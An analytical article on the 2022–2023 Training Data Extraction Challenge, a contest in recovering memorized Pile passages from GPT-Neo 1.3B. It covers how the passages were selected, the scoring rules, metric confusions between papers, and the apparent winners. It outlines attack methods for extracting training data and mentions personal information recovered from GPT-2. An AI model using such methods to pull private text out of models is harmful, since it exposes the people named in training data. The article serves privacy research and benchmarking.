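# The 2022–2023 Training Data Extraction Challenge on GPT-Neo and the Methods That Did Best on It

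## Memorized training text and why the contest was held

The Training Data Extraction Challenge was a public contest in recovering text that a language model had memorized during training. It ran from August 2022 to January 2023. The target was GPT-Neo 1.3B, an openly available model whose training data is also public. Entrants received 50 tokens (words or pieces of words) from a passage in that data and had to produce the next 50 exactly.

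Eight researchers organized the contest: Nicholas Carlini, Christopher A. Choquette-Choo, Daphne Ippolito, Matthew Jagielski, Katherine Lee, Milad Nasr, Florian Tramèr and Chiyuan Zhang. Most of them worked at Google. The contest's home page, Google Research's *Training Data Extraction Challenge* (2022), is hosted with the company's research code, with a note that it is not an officially supported Google project.

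The contest was one of three competitions at the first IEEE Conference on Secure and Trustworthy Machine Learning (SaTML), which IEEE scheduled for February 8–10, 2023, in Raleigh, North Carolina. In another, MICO, entrants had to decide whether given records had been in a model's training data, according to Microsoft's *Announcing the Winners of the MICO Competition*. Microsoft offered $2,000 to the winner of each MICO track, but the extraction contest had no prize.

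### Tokens, loss and perplexity

A language model handles text as a sequence of tokens from a fixed vocabulary. A common word is usually one token, while a rare name or a long number takes several. GPT-Neo 1.3B uses the same tokenizer as GPT-2, an earlier model from OpenAI, and *Romantic-Computing* (2022) lists a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens for both families. Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022) report in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* that fifty tokens of GPT-Neo's training data average 127 characters or 25 words, longer than a typical English sentence.

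At each position the model takes the tokens so far and gives every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. The probability of a whole text follows from the chain rule. Take the probability of the first token, multiply it by the probability of the second given the first, then by that of the third given the first two, and so on:

$$\Pr(x_1,\dots,x_n)=\prod_{i=1}^{n}\Pr(x_i\mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})$$

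For long texts this product becomes vanishingly small, so researchers work with logarithms. The loss of a text is the average negative log probability of its tokens, and its perplexity is the exponential of the loss:

$$\text{loss}=-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log \Pr(x_i\mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1}),\qquad \text{perplexity}=e^{\text{loss}}$$

Suppose a text has three tokens and the model gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125. The product is 1/64, or about 0.016. The negative natural logarithms are 0.693, 1.386 and 2.079. Their average, 1.386, is the loss, and the exponential of the loss, 4, is the perplexity. A perplexity of 4 is equivalent to a choice among four equally likely tokens at each step. If the probabilities are instead 0.90, 0.95 and 0.99, the product is 0.846, the loss is 0.056 and the perplexity is 1.06, close to the minimum of 1. Memorized text tends to have low perplexity,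 as in this second case.

Training reduces a model's loss on its training texts. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2020) pointed out in *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* that a model could meet this objective perfectly by memorizing which token follows every prefix in its data.

### GPT-Neo 1.3B and the Pile

GPT-Neo is a family of models that the research group EleutherAI released in 2021, based on the architecture of OpenAI's GPT-3. GPT-Neo 1.3B has 1.3 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, while GPT-3 had 175 billion. According to the model card, EleutherAI's *GPT-Neo 1.3B*, EleutherAI trained the model on 380 billion tokens of the Pile, a text collection it had built for the purpose.

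*The Pile* (Gao, Biderman and colleagues, 2021) describes 825 GiB of mostly English text from 22 sources. The largest are filtered web pages (227 GiB), books from a private file-sharing site (101 GiB), GitHub code (95 GiB) and biomedical articles (90 GiB). Smaller sources include court opinions, patents, film subtitles, chat logs and emails from the Enron corporation (under 1 GiB).

The Pile's builders repeated the sources they thought were better. One pass over the Pile includes the web pages once but Wikipedia three times, which brings the effective size to 1,254 GiB. At the collection's average of 0.293 tokens per byte, that is roughly 395 billion tokens, so GPT-Neo 1.3B was trained on about one pass of the weighted collection. A passage could still appear far more often, because many documents share text. *Localizing Paragraph Memorization in Language Models* (2024) reports one paragraph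 that occurs 40,382 times in the Pile.

GPT-Neo's open training data matters more for research on memorization than the model's quality. Anyone with a copy of that dataset, the Pile, can check whether it contains a string that GPT-Neo produces. Nobody outside OpenAI could do that for GPT-2, because OpenAI never released its training data.

The model card also gives an average perplexity on the Pile of 6.159. At that perplexity, a model that draws its tokens at random according to their probabilities has about a 3 in 10<sup>40</sup> chance of producing the 50 particular tokens the contest required. Even if every correct token had a probability of 0.9, the chance would be only about half a percent; at 0.99 it would be about 60%. So a model that reproduces 50 tokens exactly has almost certainly memorized the passage, unless the passage is trivially easy to continue, such as a count from 1 to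 100.

### Memorization, extraction and membership inference

Memorization has many definitions, and the one closest to the contest comes from the 2022 study by Carlini and colleagues. A string *s* is *extractable with k tokens of context* if the training data contains some prefix of *k* tokens followed directly by *s*, and the model outputs *s* when given that prefix under greedy decoding, which picks the most probable token at every step. The match must be verbatim, so a paraphrase or a copy with one wrong token does not count.

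To test whether GPT-Neo 1.3B could be completing passages by good guessing alone, the study compared it with a GPT-2 model of similar size trained on different web text. On a sample chosen to include many repeated passages, GPT-Neo completed about 40% exactly, while GPT-2 completed about 6%. The passages GPT-2 completed were mostly number sequences, repetitions and stock phrases. Most of GPT-Neo's exact completions therefore reflect what it had seen in training.

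Extraction means recovering training text by querying the model. In membership inference, a more modest attack, the attacker already has a text and wants to know whether it was in the training data. The usual clue is the loss, which tends to be lower on training text because the model gives that text a higher probability. This clue is weak in large language models. GPT-2's training loss was only about 10% below its loss on unseen text, and *Pop Quiz Attack* (2026) attributes the continuing difficulty to the scale of the training data and the overlap between seen and unseen text. But the central point of the GPT-2 work was that a model can thoroughly memorize particular passages even when its average loss is barely lower on training text than on unseen text.

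Membership inference is also a component of extraction. An attacker can make a model produce any amount of text, but most of it will not be copied from the training data, so the attacker needs a way to identify the parts that are.

### From 600 examples to one percent of the Pile

The attack on GPT-2, posted in December 2020 and published at the USENIX Security conference in 2021, worked this way. Carlini and colleagues generated three sets of 200,000 samples from the largest GPT-2, which has 1.5 billion parameters. One set started from an empty prompt, another used extra randomness for the first tokens, and the third started from short snippets of web text. They ranked each set by six measures and took 100 highly ranked samples for each of the 18 combinations of set and measure, 1,800 in all. They searched Google for the text by hand and asked OpenAI to confirm the matches against the original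 data.

Of the examples inspected, 604 distinct ones, or a third, were memorized. They included news headlines, license texts, code, and one private individual's name, address, email address, phone number and fax number.

The measure used to rank samples strongly affected how many memorized ones were found. Ranking by GPT-2's perplexity found only 9 memorized samples out of 100 in the empty-prompt set, because the model also gives high probability to junk such as a single repeated phrase. Comparing perplexity with how much the compression program zlib could shrink the text raised that to 59. The same comparison found 67 in the set that began from web text, the highest count in the study.

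Six hundred examples is very little out of 40 GB. Google Research's contest page gives the share as 0.00000015% of the training data, but that must be wrong, because 0.00000015% of 40 GB is only 60 bytes. At a hundred bytes per example, the true figure would be nearer 0.00015%. The organizers' argument still holds, because the corrected share is also tiny. Everyone involved took the 600 examples as a loose lower bound on memorization, since a few people could check only so much text by hand.

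The 2022 study started from the training data instead. Because the Pile was available, the researchers could take passages from it, give the model the beginning of each, and check whether it produced the real ending. On randomly drawn passages, the 6-billion-parameter GPT-Neo model, also known as GPT-J, reproduced the last 50 tokens of 1,000-token sequences 7% of the time. The smallest GPT-Neo did so 4% of the time, and GPT-2, the control, 2%. The study concluded from results like these that GPT-J had memorized at least 1% of the Pile.

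They also measured what makes memorization more likely, this time on the sample heavy in repeated text:

- A tenfold increase in model size added 19 percentage points to the share of passages that the model completed exactly.
- Passages that occur more often in the training data were more likely to come out, along a steady logarithmic trend. Text that occurs only a few times rarely did.
- A longer prefix helped a great deal. GPT-J completed 33% of passages from 50 tokens of context and 65% from 450.

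The last finding matters for the contest, which gave entrants 50 tokens of preceding text. Some memorized text can't be extracted unless the attacker already knows much of what comes before it, and the study concluded that extracting it would take "qualitatively new attack strategies".

The organizers held the contest because known attacks had confirmed 600 memorized examples, while models appeared to memorize up to a few percent of their training data, which suggested that attacks could be improved. Both results came from the organizers' own earlier work. Six of the eight had written the 2022 study, and four of those six had also worked on the GPT-2 attack.

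The earlier attacks turned out to be less weak than the organizers had thought. After the contest, *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) reran the GPT-2 style of attack on open models, using five-token prompts from Wikipedia and checking the output automatically against the training data. Seven of the eight organizers worked on the paper. A billion tokens from GPT-Neo 1.3B contained 365,479 distinct 50-token strings from its training set. The old attack had already been producing a lot of memorized text, and the main thing missing was a way to recognize it.

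The same paper recovered more than ten thousand training examples from ChatGPT for about $200 in queries. *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) cites later work that reconstructed some copyrighted books almost completely from open models. By comparison, the numbers that motivated the contest are out of date. But these results mostly concern the total amount of text extracted. They are much less informative about whether an attacker can extract a particular passage, which was the contest's subject.

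### Why targeted extraction

The GPT-2 attack was untargeted, meaning that any memorized text counted as a success. In a targeted attack, the passage is fixed in advance. The organizers give the example of a training set that contains the sentence "My phone number is 123-4567". The attacker receives the prefix "My phone number is" and has to produce the suffix "123-4567", so someone else's phone number would be wrong even if the model had memorized it.

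Google Research's page gives two reasons for preferring this targeted version. One is that it matters more for security, because an attacker who can recover information on a chosen subject is more dangerous than one who collects arbitrary and possibly uninteresting fragments. The GPT-2 paper had already said that targeted attacks could do more harm, and it avoided them partly so as not to give real attackers a tool to use against particular people. The contest did call for targeted attacks, but on text that was already public.

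The reason is sound, but it assumes that the attacker knows the exact 50 tokens before the secret. An attacker could plausibly know them for a standard form or a contract with a known opening, but this is unlikely for most private text. The 2022 study noted that a practical attack cannot necessarily prompt a model with its own training data. A high score in the contest would therefore show what a well-informed attacker can do, which is quite different from what a stranger can do.

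The other reason for choosing targeted attacks is that they are easier to score, since each guess only has to be compared once with the true suffix. To score an untargeted attack, a judge has to search more than 800 GB of text for every string submitted. Several of the organizers had built an index that made such searches feasible, but it would have been unreasonable to expect every entrant to do the same.

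This simple comparison can miss memorized text when the same prefix occurs in several places with different continuations, because a model can reproduce one of them perfectly but be tested against another. In the 2022 study, for passages that occur 100 times in the Pile, 32.6% of the model's outputs appeared somewhere in the collection, but only 15.8% matched the continuation under test. The contest's organizers avoided this problem by using only prefixes with a single continuation in the Pile.

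## How the 20,000 passages were chosen

A passage had to meet two conditions to enter the contest. It had to satisfy the single-continuation rule, and GPT-Neo had to produce its suffix exactly when given enough of the text before it. On Google Research's contest page, the organizers describe the resulting 20,000 examples as "somewhat easy-to-extract".

### From the Pile to the benchmark

The organizers state these two conditions on the page and leave the procedure to a separate file, detailed_description.pdf. A step-by-step account comes from Al-Kaswan, Izadi and van Deursen (2024), in *Traces of Memorisation in Large Language Models for Code*. The three, from Delft University of Technology, had entered the contest themselves. In their account, the organizers

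1. collected every distinct run of 150 tokens in the Pile;
2. kept the runs that occur at least five times;
3. split each run into 50 tokens of earlier context, a 50-token prefix and a 50-token suffix;
4. gave GPT-Neo the earlier context and the prefix, 100 tokens in all, and let it continue by greedy decoding;
5. kept the passage if the model's next 50 tokens matched the suffix exactly;
6. removed the earlier context and built the contest from the prefixes and suffixes.

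The check for a single continuation must also come somewhere in this sequence. The Delft authors mention it only to explain that they left it out for their own dataset of code because it would have taken too much computation.

GPT-Neo can finish each of these passages when given a longer stretch of the preceding text. The task is difficult because the attacker has only the last 50 tokens of that stretch, and ordinary decoding from those tokens fails for some passages.

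The sources disagree about how long the earlier context was. The contest page says the organizers' script produces an extra file with 100 tokens of context before each prefix, for 200 tokens in total. The Delft authors give 50 tokens of context and 150 in total. The contest page is right about the released data, because *Knowledge Unlearning for Mitigating Privacy Risks in Language Models* (Jang, Yoon and colleagues, 2022), which used the examples by October 2022, also describes them as 200 tokens long. How much of that context GPT-Neo received during selection is less clear. The organizers may have prompted it with only the last 100 tokens before the suffix, as the Delft authors describe, and released more context than they had used. Or the Delft authors may have thought that the 100 tokens of context included the prefix. The organizers' wording, that "there exists a prefix length" at which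 the model succeeds, fits both explanations.

### Training, validation and test sets

The organizers announced three sets, all sampled in the same way: 15,000 training examples with their suffixes, 1,000 validation examples and 1,000 test examples. These total 17,000, and the page does not list the other 3,000. They may have been a reserve, or 20,000 may be a figure from an early plan that nobody corrected.

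The organizers planned to release the test suffixes on January 27, 2023, the day the test round closed, but according to Al-Kaswan and colleagues, they never released the test examples. Researchers who used the benchmark afterwards therefore made their own test sets in different ways. The contest entry described in *Targeted Attack on GPT-Neo for the SATML Language Model Data Extraction Challenge* (Al-Kaswan, Izadi and van Deursen, 2023) held back the last 1,000 training examples, as the organizers advised. Two papers on soft prompts, *Controlling the Extraction of Memorized Data from Large Language Models via Prompt-Tuning* (2023) and *Ethicist* (2023), split the 15,000 training examples at random. *Bag of Tricks for Training Data Extraction from Language Models* (Yu, Pang and colleagues, 2023) and *On the Effectiveness of Membership Inference in Targeted Data Extraction* (Al Sahili, Chehab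 and Tajeddine, 2025) each compared methods of generating and ranking candidates on 1,000 examples.

| Work | Examples for development | Examples for testing |
|---|---|---|
| Al-Kaswan and colleagues (contest entry) | first 14,000 | last 1,000, then the 1,000 validation examples |
| *Controlling the Extraction of Memorized Data from Large Language Models via Prompt-Tuning* | 14,000 at random | the other 1,000, with a new split for each of five runs |
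| *Ethicist* | 12,600 for training and 1,400 for validation, at random | 1,000 |
| Yu and colleagues | 19,000 | 1,000 |
| Al Sahili and colleagues | not specified | 1,000 |

The figures from Yu and colleagues add up to the advertised total of 20,000, which is 3,000 more than the three announced sets contain.

These differences limit how finely anyone can compare published results. If a method truly succeeds on half of all such passages, its measured rate on a random 1,000 has a standard error of

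$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5\times 0.5}{1000}}\approx 0.016,$$

or 1.6 percentage points. Two equally good methods, each tested on its own random thousand, could easily come out four points apart by luck.

The passages may also resemble one another. Jang and colleagues trained GPT-Neo to forget batches of them one after another, and later batches took far fewer training steps than the first. They suggest this may be because the 15,000 examples are similar. If so, a random split can put passages similar to a test passage into the training set, which would help any attack that learns from the training examples.

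### "Well specified" does not mean "appears once"

The organizers call an example "well specified" if it satisfies the single-continuation rule. The rule counts different continuations, so it doesn't limit how often the passage occurs.

Suppose 40 books in a collection contain the words "Printed by Hollis & Sons," always followed by "12 Mill Lane, Leeds." The prefix has only one continuation, so the example is well specified even though the passage occurs 40 times. If a 41st book had "9 Dock Street, Hull" after the same words, the prefix would have two continuations and the organizers would discard it. A passage that occurs only once is also well specified, which is probably why some readers confused being well specified with occurring only once.

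The rule compares exact strings, so it can't remove every ambiguity. *Mosaic Memory* (2024) reports that almost 30% of the Pile's duplicated sequences also have at least one near-copy that differs by no more than four replaced tokens. If one of those replacements falls inside the prefix, the two versions count as different prefixes, and both can pass the check even if their suffixes differ. Yu and colleagues print one failure that looks like a case of this. Given the start of a common software licence, the model produced the right words but broke a line one word later than the true suffix does.

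### Once, or at least five times?

Yu and colleagues state that every 100-token passage in the dataset appears only once in the training data, but Al-Kaswan and colleagues state in their 2024 paper that the organizers kept only sequences with at least five duplicates. What the benchmark measures depends on which statement is correct.

Yu and colleagues describe the task as extracting "1-eidetic" memorized text. In the GPT-2 study, which introduced the term, a string is *k*-eidetic memorized if an attacker can extract it from the model and it appears in at most *k* training examples. A low *k* is more worrying for privacy because a private phone number may appear in only one document. Yu and colleagues present their setting as riskier and harder than extracting repeated text. Al Sahili and colleagues also describe the text as appearing only once in the training data. So does *A Prior-Aware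 Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization* (Tiwari, Trachtenberg and Suh, 2026), which cites Yu and colleagues for the dataset.

The claim is almost certainly wrong. The contest page contains nothing like it, only the rule of one suffix per prefix, which the Delft contest paper and *Ethicist* both restate correctly.

The passages themselves are also evidence against a filter that kept only strings occurring once. The successful extractions that Yu and colleagues print include the MIT software licence and a Sun Microsystems copyright header, both of which programmers paste into many files. Jang and colleagues print an example from the Pile's books, a page of HarperCollins office addresses like those at the end of many of the publisher's ebooks. Different line breaks or comment marks could make a particular 100-token string rarer than the wording suggests, but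 it would be strange for such a filter to return so much boilerplate.

The Pile also repeats some text deliberately, and includes the whole of Wikipedia three times. Jang and colleagues name Wikipedia among the domains of their target data, so any passage they took from it must occur more than once in the Pile. *What's In My Big Data?* (2023) counts 139 million documents in the collection that share their full text with at least one other, in 64.6 million groups.

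Weaker evidence from Jang and colleagues also suggests that the passages were duplicated in the training data. They compared GPT-Neo with OPT, a family of Meta models whose training data included part of the Pile with duplicates removed. GPT-Neo 1.3B's most probable next token was correct for 92.2% of tokens in the challenge passages, compared with 67.1% for the OPT model of the same size. If the passages had been unique, removing duplicates should have made little difference. But OPT's developers used only some of the Pile's sources, so OPT may never have seen many of these passages.

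The passages generally do repeat, but it is less certain that each occurs at least five times, because only the Delft paper gives that number. The same paper also reverses the uniqueness rule, giving it as one prefix for each suffix. The threshold of five is still probably right. The paper cites the organizers' repository, where the detailed description was posted, and nothing on the contest page conflicts with the number. It also fits the finding of Carlini and colleagues that models rarely reproduce text that appeared only a few times in their training data.

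The benchmark results concern repeated text, which is easier to extract. Nasr and colleagues also found this when they plotted extraction against the number of duplicates in the Pile. The results therefore do not show how well an attacker can recover a secret that appears in one document.

The correction also helps explain a 2026 result. Tiwari and colleagues tested whether a suffix is likely only after its own prefix or also after many unrelated prefixes drawn from the training data. They classed around 40% of the challenge sequences as "common", meaning the suffix is likely in general, and were surprised by this in passages that occur only once. It is much less surprising in licences and publishers' notices, which share stock phrases with thousands of other documents.

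### What the selection does to a success rate

The benchmark contains only passages that GPT-Neo had already completed correctly. A score of 50% therefore means that an attack recovered half of a set of passages known to be extractable. The score does not measure how much of the Pile, or of the text an attacker might care about, can be recovered from a 50-token prefix.

Let *q* be the share of all passages in the Pile that would pass the organizers' selection, *r* the success rate on those passages, and *r′* the success rate on the rest. The rate for the Pile at large is

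$$q\,r+(1-q)\,r'.$$

The organizers give no figure for *q* on the contest page. If *q* were 1%, the lower bound for the larger GPT-J model, and *r* were 50% with *r′* close to zero, the overall rate would be about half a percent. The actual *r′* is not quite zero, because the selection also excluded memorized passages that had several continuations or, according to the Delft account, too few copies.

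Results from Jang and colleagues show directly how unusual the chosen passages are. On 10,000 passages from the Pile's validation set, which GPT-Neo had not seen in training, the 1.3B model's most probable token was correct 33% of the time, compared with the 92.2% given above for the challenge passages. Extraction rates on the benchmark are therefore bound to be far higher than on randomly selected prefixes, and *Ethicist* is too cautious in saying they "may be higher".

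This selection makes it easier to compare attacks. On randomly drawn passages, most attempts would fail because the model had never memorized the text, and the best attack would look little better than the worst. The organizers know that the model can produce each suffix, and the single-continuation rule means that the 50-token prefix is enough, in principle, to identify it. They concluded that a sufficiently strong attack should be able to complete every example. That is a reasonable hope but not a guarantee, because there may be no practical way to make the model produce a memorized passage from its prefix, even when the prefix is unique.

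### Rebuilding the data after the Pile's withdrawal

The organizers published a list of pointers into the Pile rather than hosting the passages in their own repository. An accompanying script uses the pointers to extract the text from the user's own copy of the Pile. For people without a copy, the organizers linked to an unofficial repository that contains the passages, maintained by a collaborator at ETH Zürich.

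Al-Kaswan and colleagues note that by December 2023 the Pile was no longer publicly available, after a copyright takedown request against Books3, a large collection of books. The *Datasheet for the Pile* (2022) confirms that the Pile includes all of Books3. Without public access, the pointers are useful only to people who already have the Pile or can obtain a copy privately.

The ETH Zürich files are enough to run an attack and score it on the training examples, and Al Sahili and colleagues were still using 1,000 of the benchmark's passages in December 2025. But checking how the benchmark was built requires searching the whole collection, whether to count how often a passage occurs, to confirm that its prefix has one continuation, or to draw a new sample by the same rules.

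Reassembling the Pile from its sources would be a poor substitute. Gao and colleagues published the code that prepared each component, but a rebuilt collection would need the same text in the same order for the pointers to lead to the right passages, and Books3 would still be missing. Newer open collections don't help either. *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025) brings together public-domain and openly licensed text from 30 sources, but GPT-Neo wasn't trained on it, so it can't be used to check which passages were in GPT-Neo's training data or how many times they appeared. Counting would settle the dispute over once or five times, but the takedown has left few people able to do it.

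## Rules, scoring and the record of who won

Besides recovering suffixes, entrants had to judge which of their guesses were right, because the organizers planned to read each list from the top and stop at the 100th error.

### The list of guesses

An entry was a file with one guess per line, ordered from most to least confident. Each line held the number of a test example and the 50 tokens that the entrant proposed as its suffix. Google Research's contest page lists almost no other constraints. Entrants could make several guesses for one prefix and none for another, and guesses for the same prefix did not have to be adjacent. The sample file on the page has a guess for example 8, then one for example 12, then a different guess for example 8.

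A file could hold up to 100,000 guesses, enough for a hundred per prefix. The organizers wanted long lists to plot precision (the share of guesses that are correct) against recall (the share of test suffixes recovered). But only the first 1,100 lines could affect the score, because a list could contain at most 1,000 correct suffixes and counting stopped at 100 errors.

Extra guesses for the same prefix were risky. Each prefix has only one true continuation, so at least one of two different guesses must be wrong, and entrants submitted the whole list without learning which guesses had succeeded. A second guess was still worth making if it was more likely to be right than the best guess for some other prefix. For example, if an attacker gives the two best candidates for one prefix a 50% and a 40% chance, and the best candidate for another prefix only 10%, the attacker should rank the 40% candidate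 above the 10% one. Al-Kaswan and colleagues submitted only one guess per prefix in their contest entry, for simplicity.

### Recall at 100 errors

The contest score is the number of correct guesses before the 100th error, divided by the number of test prefixes, 1,000. An attacker with 350 correct guesses at that point scores 35%. The score measures recall at a fixed number of errors, rather than precision at a fixed recall, such as each attack's accuracy after recovering half of the suffixes.

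The order of the list can change the score even when the guesses stay the same. Take a smaller contest with ten prefixes, in which counting stops at the second error. An attacker has one guess for each prefix, and six of the ten are right. Here are the same ten guesses in two orders, with the ones that come after the stop in parentheses:

| Order | Guesses from top to bottom | Correct before the stop | Score |
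|---|---|---|---|
| Well sorted | right, right, right, right, wrong, right, wrong (right, wrong, wrong) | 5 | 50% |
| Badly sorted | right, wrong, right, wrong (right, right, wrong, right, right, wrong) | 2 | 20% |

Top-guess accuracy is 60% in both cases.

With 1,000 prefixes the difference can be larger. Suppose an attacker submits one guess per prefix and half of them are right. If the attacker could sort them perfectly, all 500 correct guesses would come before the first error, for a score of 50%. In a random order, right and wrong guesses would be about equally common all the way down, so only about 100 correct ones would come before the 100th error, for a score of 10%. More generally, an attacker with top-guess accuracy *a* and no idea which guesses to trust can expect about

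$$\frac{100\,a}{1-a}$$

correct guesses before the stop. An attacker who submits one guess per prefix can never score above *a*, however good the order.

The organizers cared about how many suffixes an attack recovers, how often its guesses are right and how long it takes. To score entries with a single number, they limited errors and running time and measured recall. They chose a limit of 100 errors after trying existing attacks, which reached about 35% recall by that point, leaving a lot of room for improvement. This limit is fairly tolerant, since an attack with 350 correct guesses and 100 errors has a precision of 78%.

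Rewarding confidence also makes sense for security because, as *Ethicist* points out, a real attacker does not have the true suffixes and has to pick the guesses most likely to be correct. An attacker with 500 correct phone numbers mixed at random among 500 wrong ones knows much less than one who can identify 300 that are almost certainly right.

### The 24-hour limit

An attack had to finish within 24 hours on a fixed machine, or 86 seconds per prefix. The organizers described it as something like a P100, an Nvidia data-center GPU from 2016, with fewer than ten processor cores. They promised to give exact specifications when the validation prefixes came out in November, but a copy of the contest page from May 2024 still has only the provisional description.

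The organizers chose a 24-hour limit because most existing attacks stopped improving after somewhat more than 10 hours of computing. With that much time, entrants would gain little just from writing faster code.

The limit was probably generous for most entrants. Al-Kaswan and colleagues needed about an hour on an RTX 3080, a newer consumer card, to generate 100 candidates for each of 1,000 prefixes, and a few seconds to run their classifier. A card several times slower would still have finished well within a day. The organizers' baseline program ran for a few hours on a P100.

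The contest page sets no limit on the time spent developing or training an attack beforehand, and it does not restrict how entrants could use GPT-Neo 1.3B. An attack that trained a soft prompt for days would apparently have been allowed, as long as it ran on the test prefixes within 24 hours.

### The same scores under different names

The organizers published their scoring program, and anyone can run it on training examples, whose suffixes are public, so later papers can report contest scores without access to the test set. These papers use different names for the scores, and "recall" alone has four meanings in the papers on this benchmark.

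| Work | Name in the paper | Term used here |
|---|---|---|
| Al-Kaswan and colleagues (contest entry) | recall of the generation step | candidate recall |
| Al-Kaswan and colleagues (contest entry) | recall after filtering | top-guess accuracy |
| Al-Kaswan and colleagues (contest entry) | recall at a 10% false positive rate | contest score |
| *Ethicist* | recall | top-guess accuracy |
| *Ethicist* | recall early stop | contest score |
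| Yu and colleagues | precision | top-guess accuracy |
| Yu and colleagues | recall | precision at the 100th error |
| *Controlling the Extraction of Memorized Data from Large Language Models via Prompt-Tuning* | exact extraction rate | top-guess accuracy |

The names in the paper by Yu and colleagues are the easiest to misread. They take the number of correct suffixes before the 100th error, *e*, and define recall as

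$$R=\frac{e}{e+100}.$$

The denominator is the number of guesses counted, so *R* is the share of those guesses that were correct, which is normally called precision. What they call precision is the share of all prefixes for which the chosen guess was correct, which is closer to the usual meaning of recall. To get the contest score from their figures, solve for *e* and divide by 1,000:

$$e=\frac{100\,R}{1-R}.$$

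Their baseline has a "recall" of 76.5% in several experiments. This gives

$$e=\frac{100\times 0.765}{0.235}\approx 325,$$

or a contest score of about 32.5%. A reader who put the 76.5% next to the 40.5% that Al-Kaswan and colleagues report for their entry would conclude that the baseline was nearly twice as good as the entry, when in fact it was clearly worse.

The formula also makes improvements look smaller than they are. If *R* rises from 76.5% to 77.5%, *e* rises from 325 to 344. In this range, one percentage point in Yu and colleagues' tables therefore corresponds to almost two points of contest score.

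The Delft phrase, "recall at a 10% false positive rate", has a different problem, because a false positive rate is normally the share of negative cases that a test wrongly marks as positive. MICO, Microsoft's membership inference contest at the same conference, used the term in that sense, ranking entries by the share of true members they identified while wrongly accepting 10% of non-members.

Al-Kaswan and colleagues instead go down their ordered list and stop "when we count 10% errors", which must mean 10% of the 1,000 prefixes, or 100 errors. In their internal test, 49.8% of the chosen guesses were correct, so 502 were wrong. Accepting 100 of those 502 gives a false positive rate, as usually defined, of about 20%. To keep that rate at 10%, they would have had to stop after about 50 errors.

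Their wording could also mean stopping when errors make up 10% of the guesses counted so far, but the baseline scores suggest otherwise. Al-Kaswan and colleagues report 30.1% for the organizers' baseline. *Ethicist*, which states that it stops at 100 errors, reports 32.2% for ranking by perplexity, and the converted baseline of Yu and colleagues is 32.5%. Some variation is expected because the implementations and test examples differ, but a rule that stopped at 10% errors would have been much stricter and would probably have put the first score well below the other two.

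All three are also somewhat below the roughly 35% the organizers mentioned. The organizers did not say on the contest page which attacks that figure came from.

### Timetable and rules against cheating

The organizers announced these dates. Deadlines ran until the day had ended everywhere on Earth.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| August 22, 2022 | announcement of the contest, with the rules and training examples |
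| November 14, 2022 | release of the validation prefixes |
| December 9, 2022 | deadline for guesses on the validation set |
| December 14, 2022 | release of the validation scores and suffixes |
| January 20, 2023 | deadline for the final code |
| January 23, 2023 | release of the test prefixes |
| January 27, 2023 | deadline for guesses on the test set and a description of the attack |

The validation round was a rehearsal in which teams could see how they compared with others and check that their files were in the right format. For the final round, they also had to send a description of two to five pages and a list of team members.

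Anyone with a copy of the Pile could easily have cheated by searching it for each prefix and copying the next 50 tokens. Many of the passages were also on the open web. The organizers asked participants not to cheat but admitted that they would probably not notice if someone did.

The organizers' main precaution was to require code three days before they released the test prefixes. To appear on the official leaderboard, a team had to submit a program that took a file of prefixes and produced the guesses. The organizers would then run the program to check that it gave the claimed answers within 24 hours. Teams could change their code after the deadline only in exceptional cases, such as when it needed a small fix to run on the test set.

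This was a sensible precaution, because a program written before the test prefixes were public couldn't contain looked-up answers unless it included a large part of the Pile, which the organizers would have had a good chance of noticing.

Entrants also could not query any other model trained on the Pile. Larger models memorize more, so an entrant could have generated the suffix with GPT-J and submitted it, and the score would then have measured GPT-J's memorization. The rules allowed models trained on other data if that data did not overlap much with the Pile. These models can help with ranking because they give an idea of how predictable a text is to a model that wasn't trained on it.

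Researchers who used the benchmark outside the contest did not have to follow these rules. *Ethicist* describes a ranking method that compares GPT-Neo with a second model. That model can be a smaller one trained on the same data, which the contest would not have allowed. Yu and colleagues also attacked the 2.7-billion-parameter GPT-Neo, which was not the contest's target. A paper may therefore report a contest score for a method that the organizers would not have accepted.

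### Who won?

The Delft team probably won, and a team that included Weichen Yu and Tianyu Pang probably came second. Both claims come from the entrants themselves. The organizers seem never to have published a ranking in any lasting form.

The organizers promised public validation scores and mentioned an official leaderboard on their page, but the copy from May 2024, more than a year after the contest, has neither. Parts of it still describe the release of the test set as a future event. The table of contents of the conference proceedings (IEEE, 2023) lists no report on the contest. For MICO, by contrast, Microsoft named the winner of every track and nearly all the runners-up, linked to descriptions of their methods, and reported 509 entries from 58 participants.

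The evidence for the Delft win is one sentence in the 2024 paper on models of code by Al-Kaswan and colleagues. They write that "the winning entry" generated 100 suffixes for each prefix and trained a binary classifier to choose among them, and they cite their own contest paper. That paper, from February 2023, describes the method but gives no placing. The university's record, which lists the work as a presentation at the conference, and Al-Kaswan's own page for the paper don't give one either.

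The evidence for second place is the homepage of Weichen Yu, first author of the *Bag of Tricks* paper. Under "Competition", it lists a "runner-up" result in the Training Data Extraction Challenge and an invitation to give a talk at SaTML. The page also names Pang, a coauthor of the paper, as a team member. *Bag of Tricks* follows the contest's setup but doesn't mention a placing, and its methods may not be exactly the ones the team submitted.

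The two claims fit together, though people do sometimes exaggerate their results. The teams claim different places, and their published scores are consistent with those claims. The Delft attack scored 40.5% on the internal test set and 41.3% on the validation set. The highest "recall" that Yu and colleagues report for GPT-Neo 1.3B, 77.6%, converts to a contest score of about 34.6%. The gap of roughly six points is about three times the standard error expected from two random samples of 1,000 examples, so it is unlikely to be due to luck.

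None of these figures is an official test score. Al-Kaswan and colleagues say the 41.3% came from running their trained classifier on the validation set, and they could have computed it themselves once the organizers had released the suffixes. The rules required the organizers to calculate final scores on the test set, but neither the contest page nor either team's paper reports any. These sources also don't give the number of teams or name anyone who finished below second place.

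It's also unclear who ran the code in the final round. Under the timetable, entrants were to run their own code on the test prefixes, but the 2024 Delft paper states that only the organizers used the test examples. The organizers may have run the submitted programs themselves and never sent out the prefixes, or the statement may mean only that they never released the test data for public download. Either way, nobody outside the contest can rerun the final scoring.

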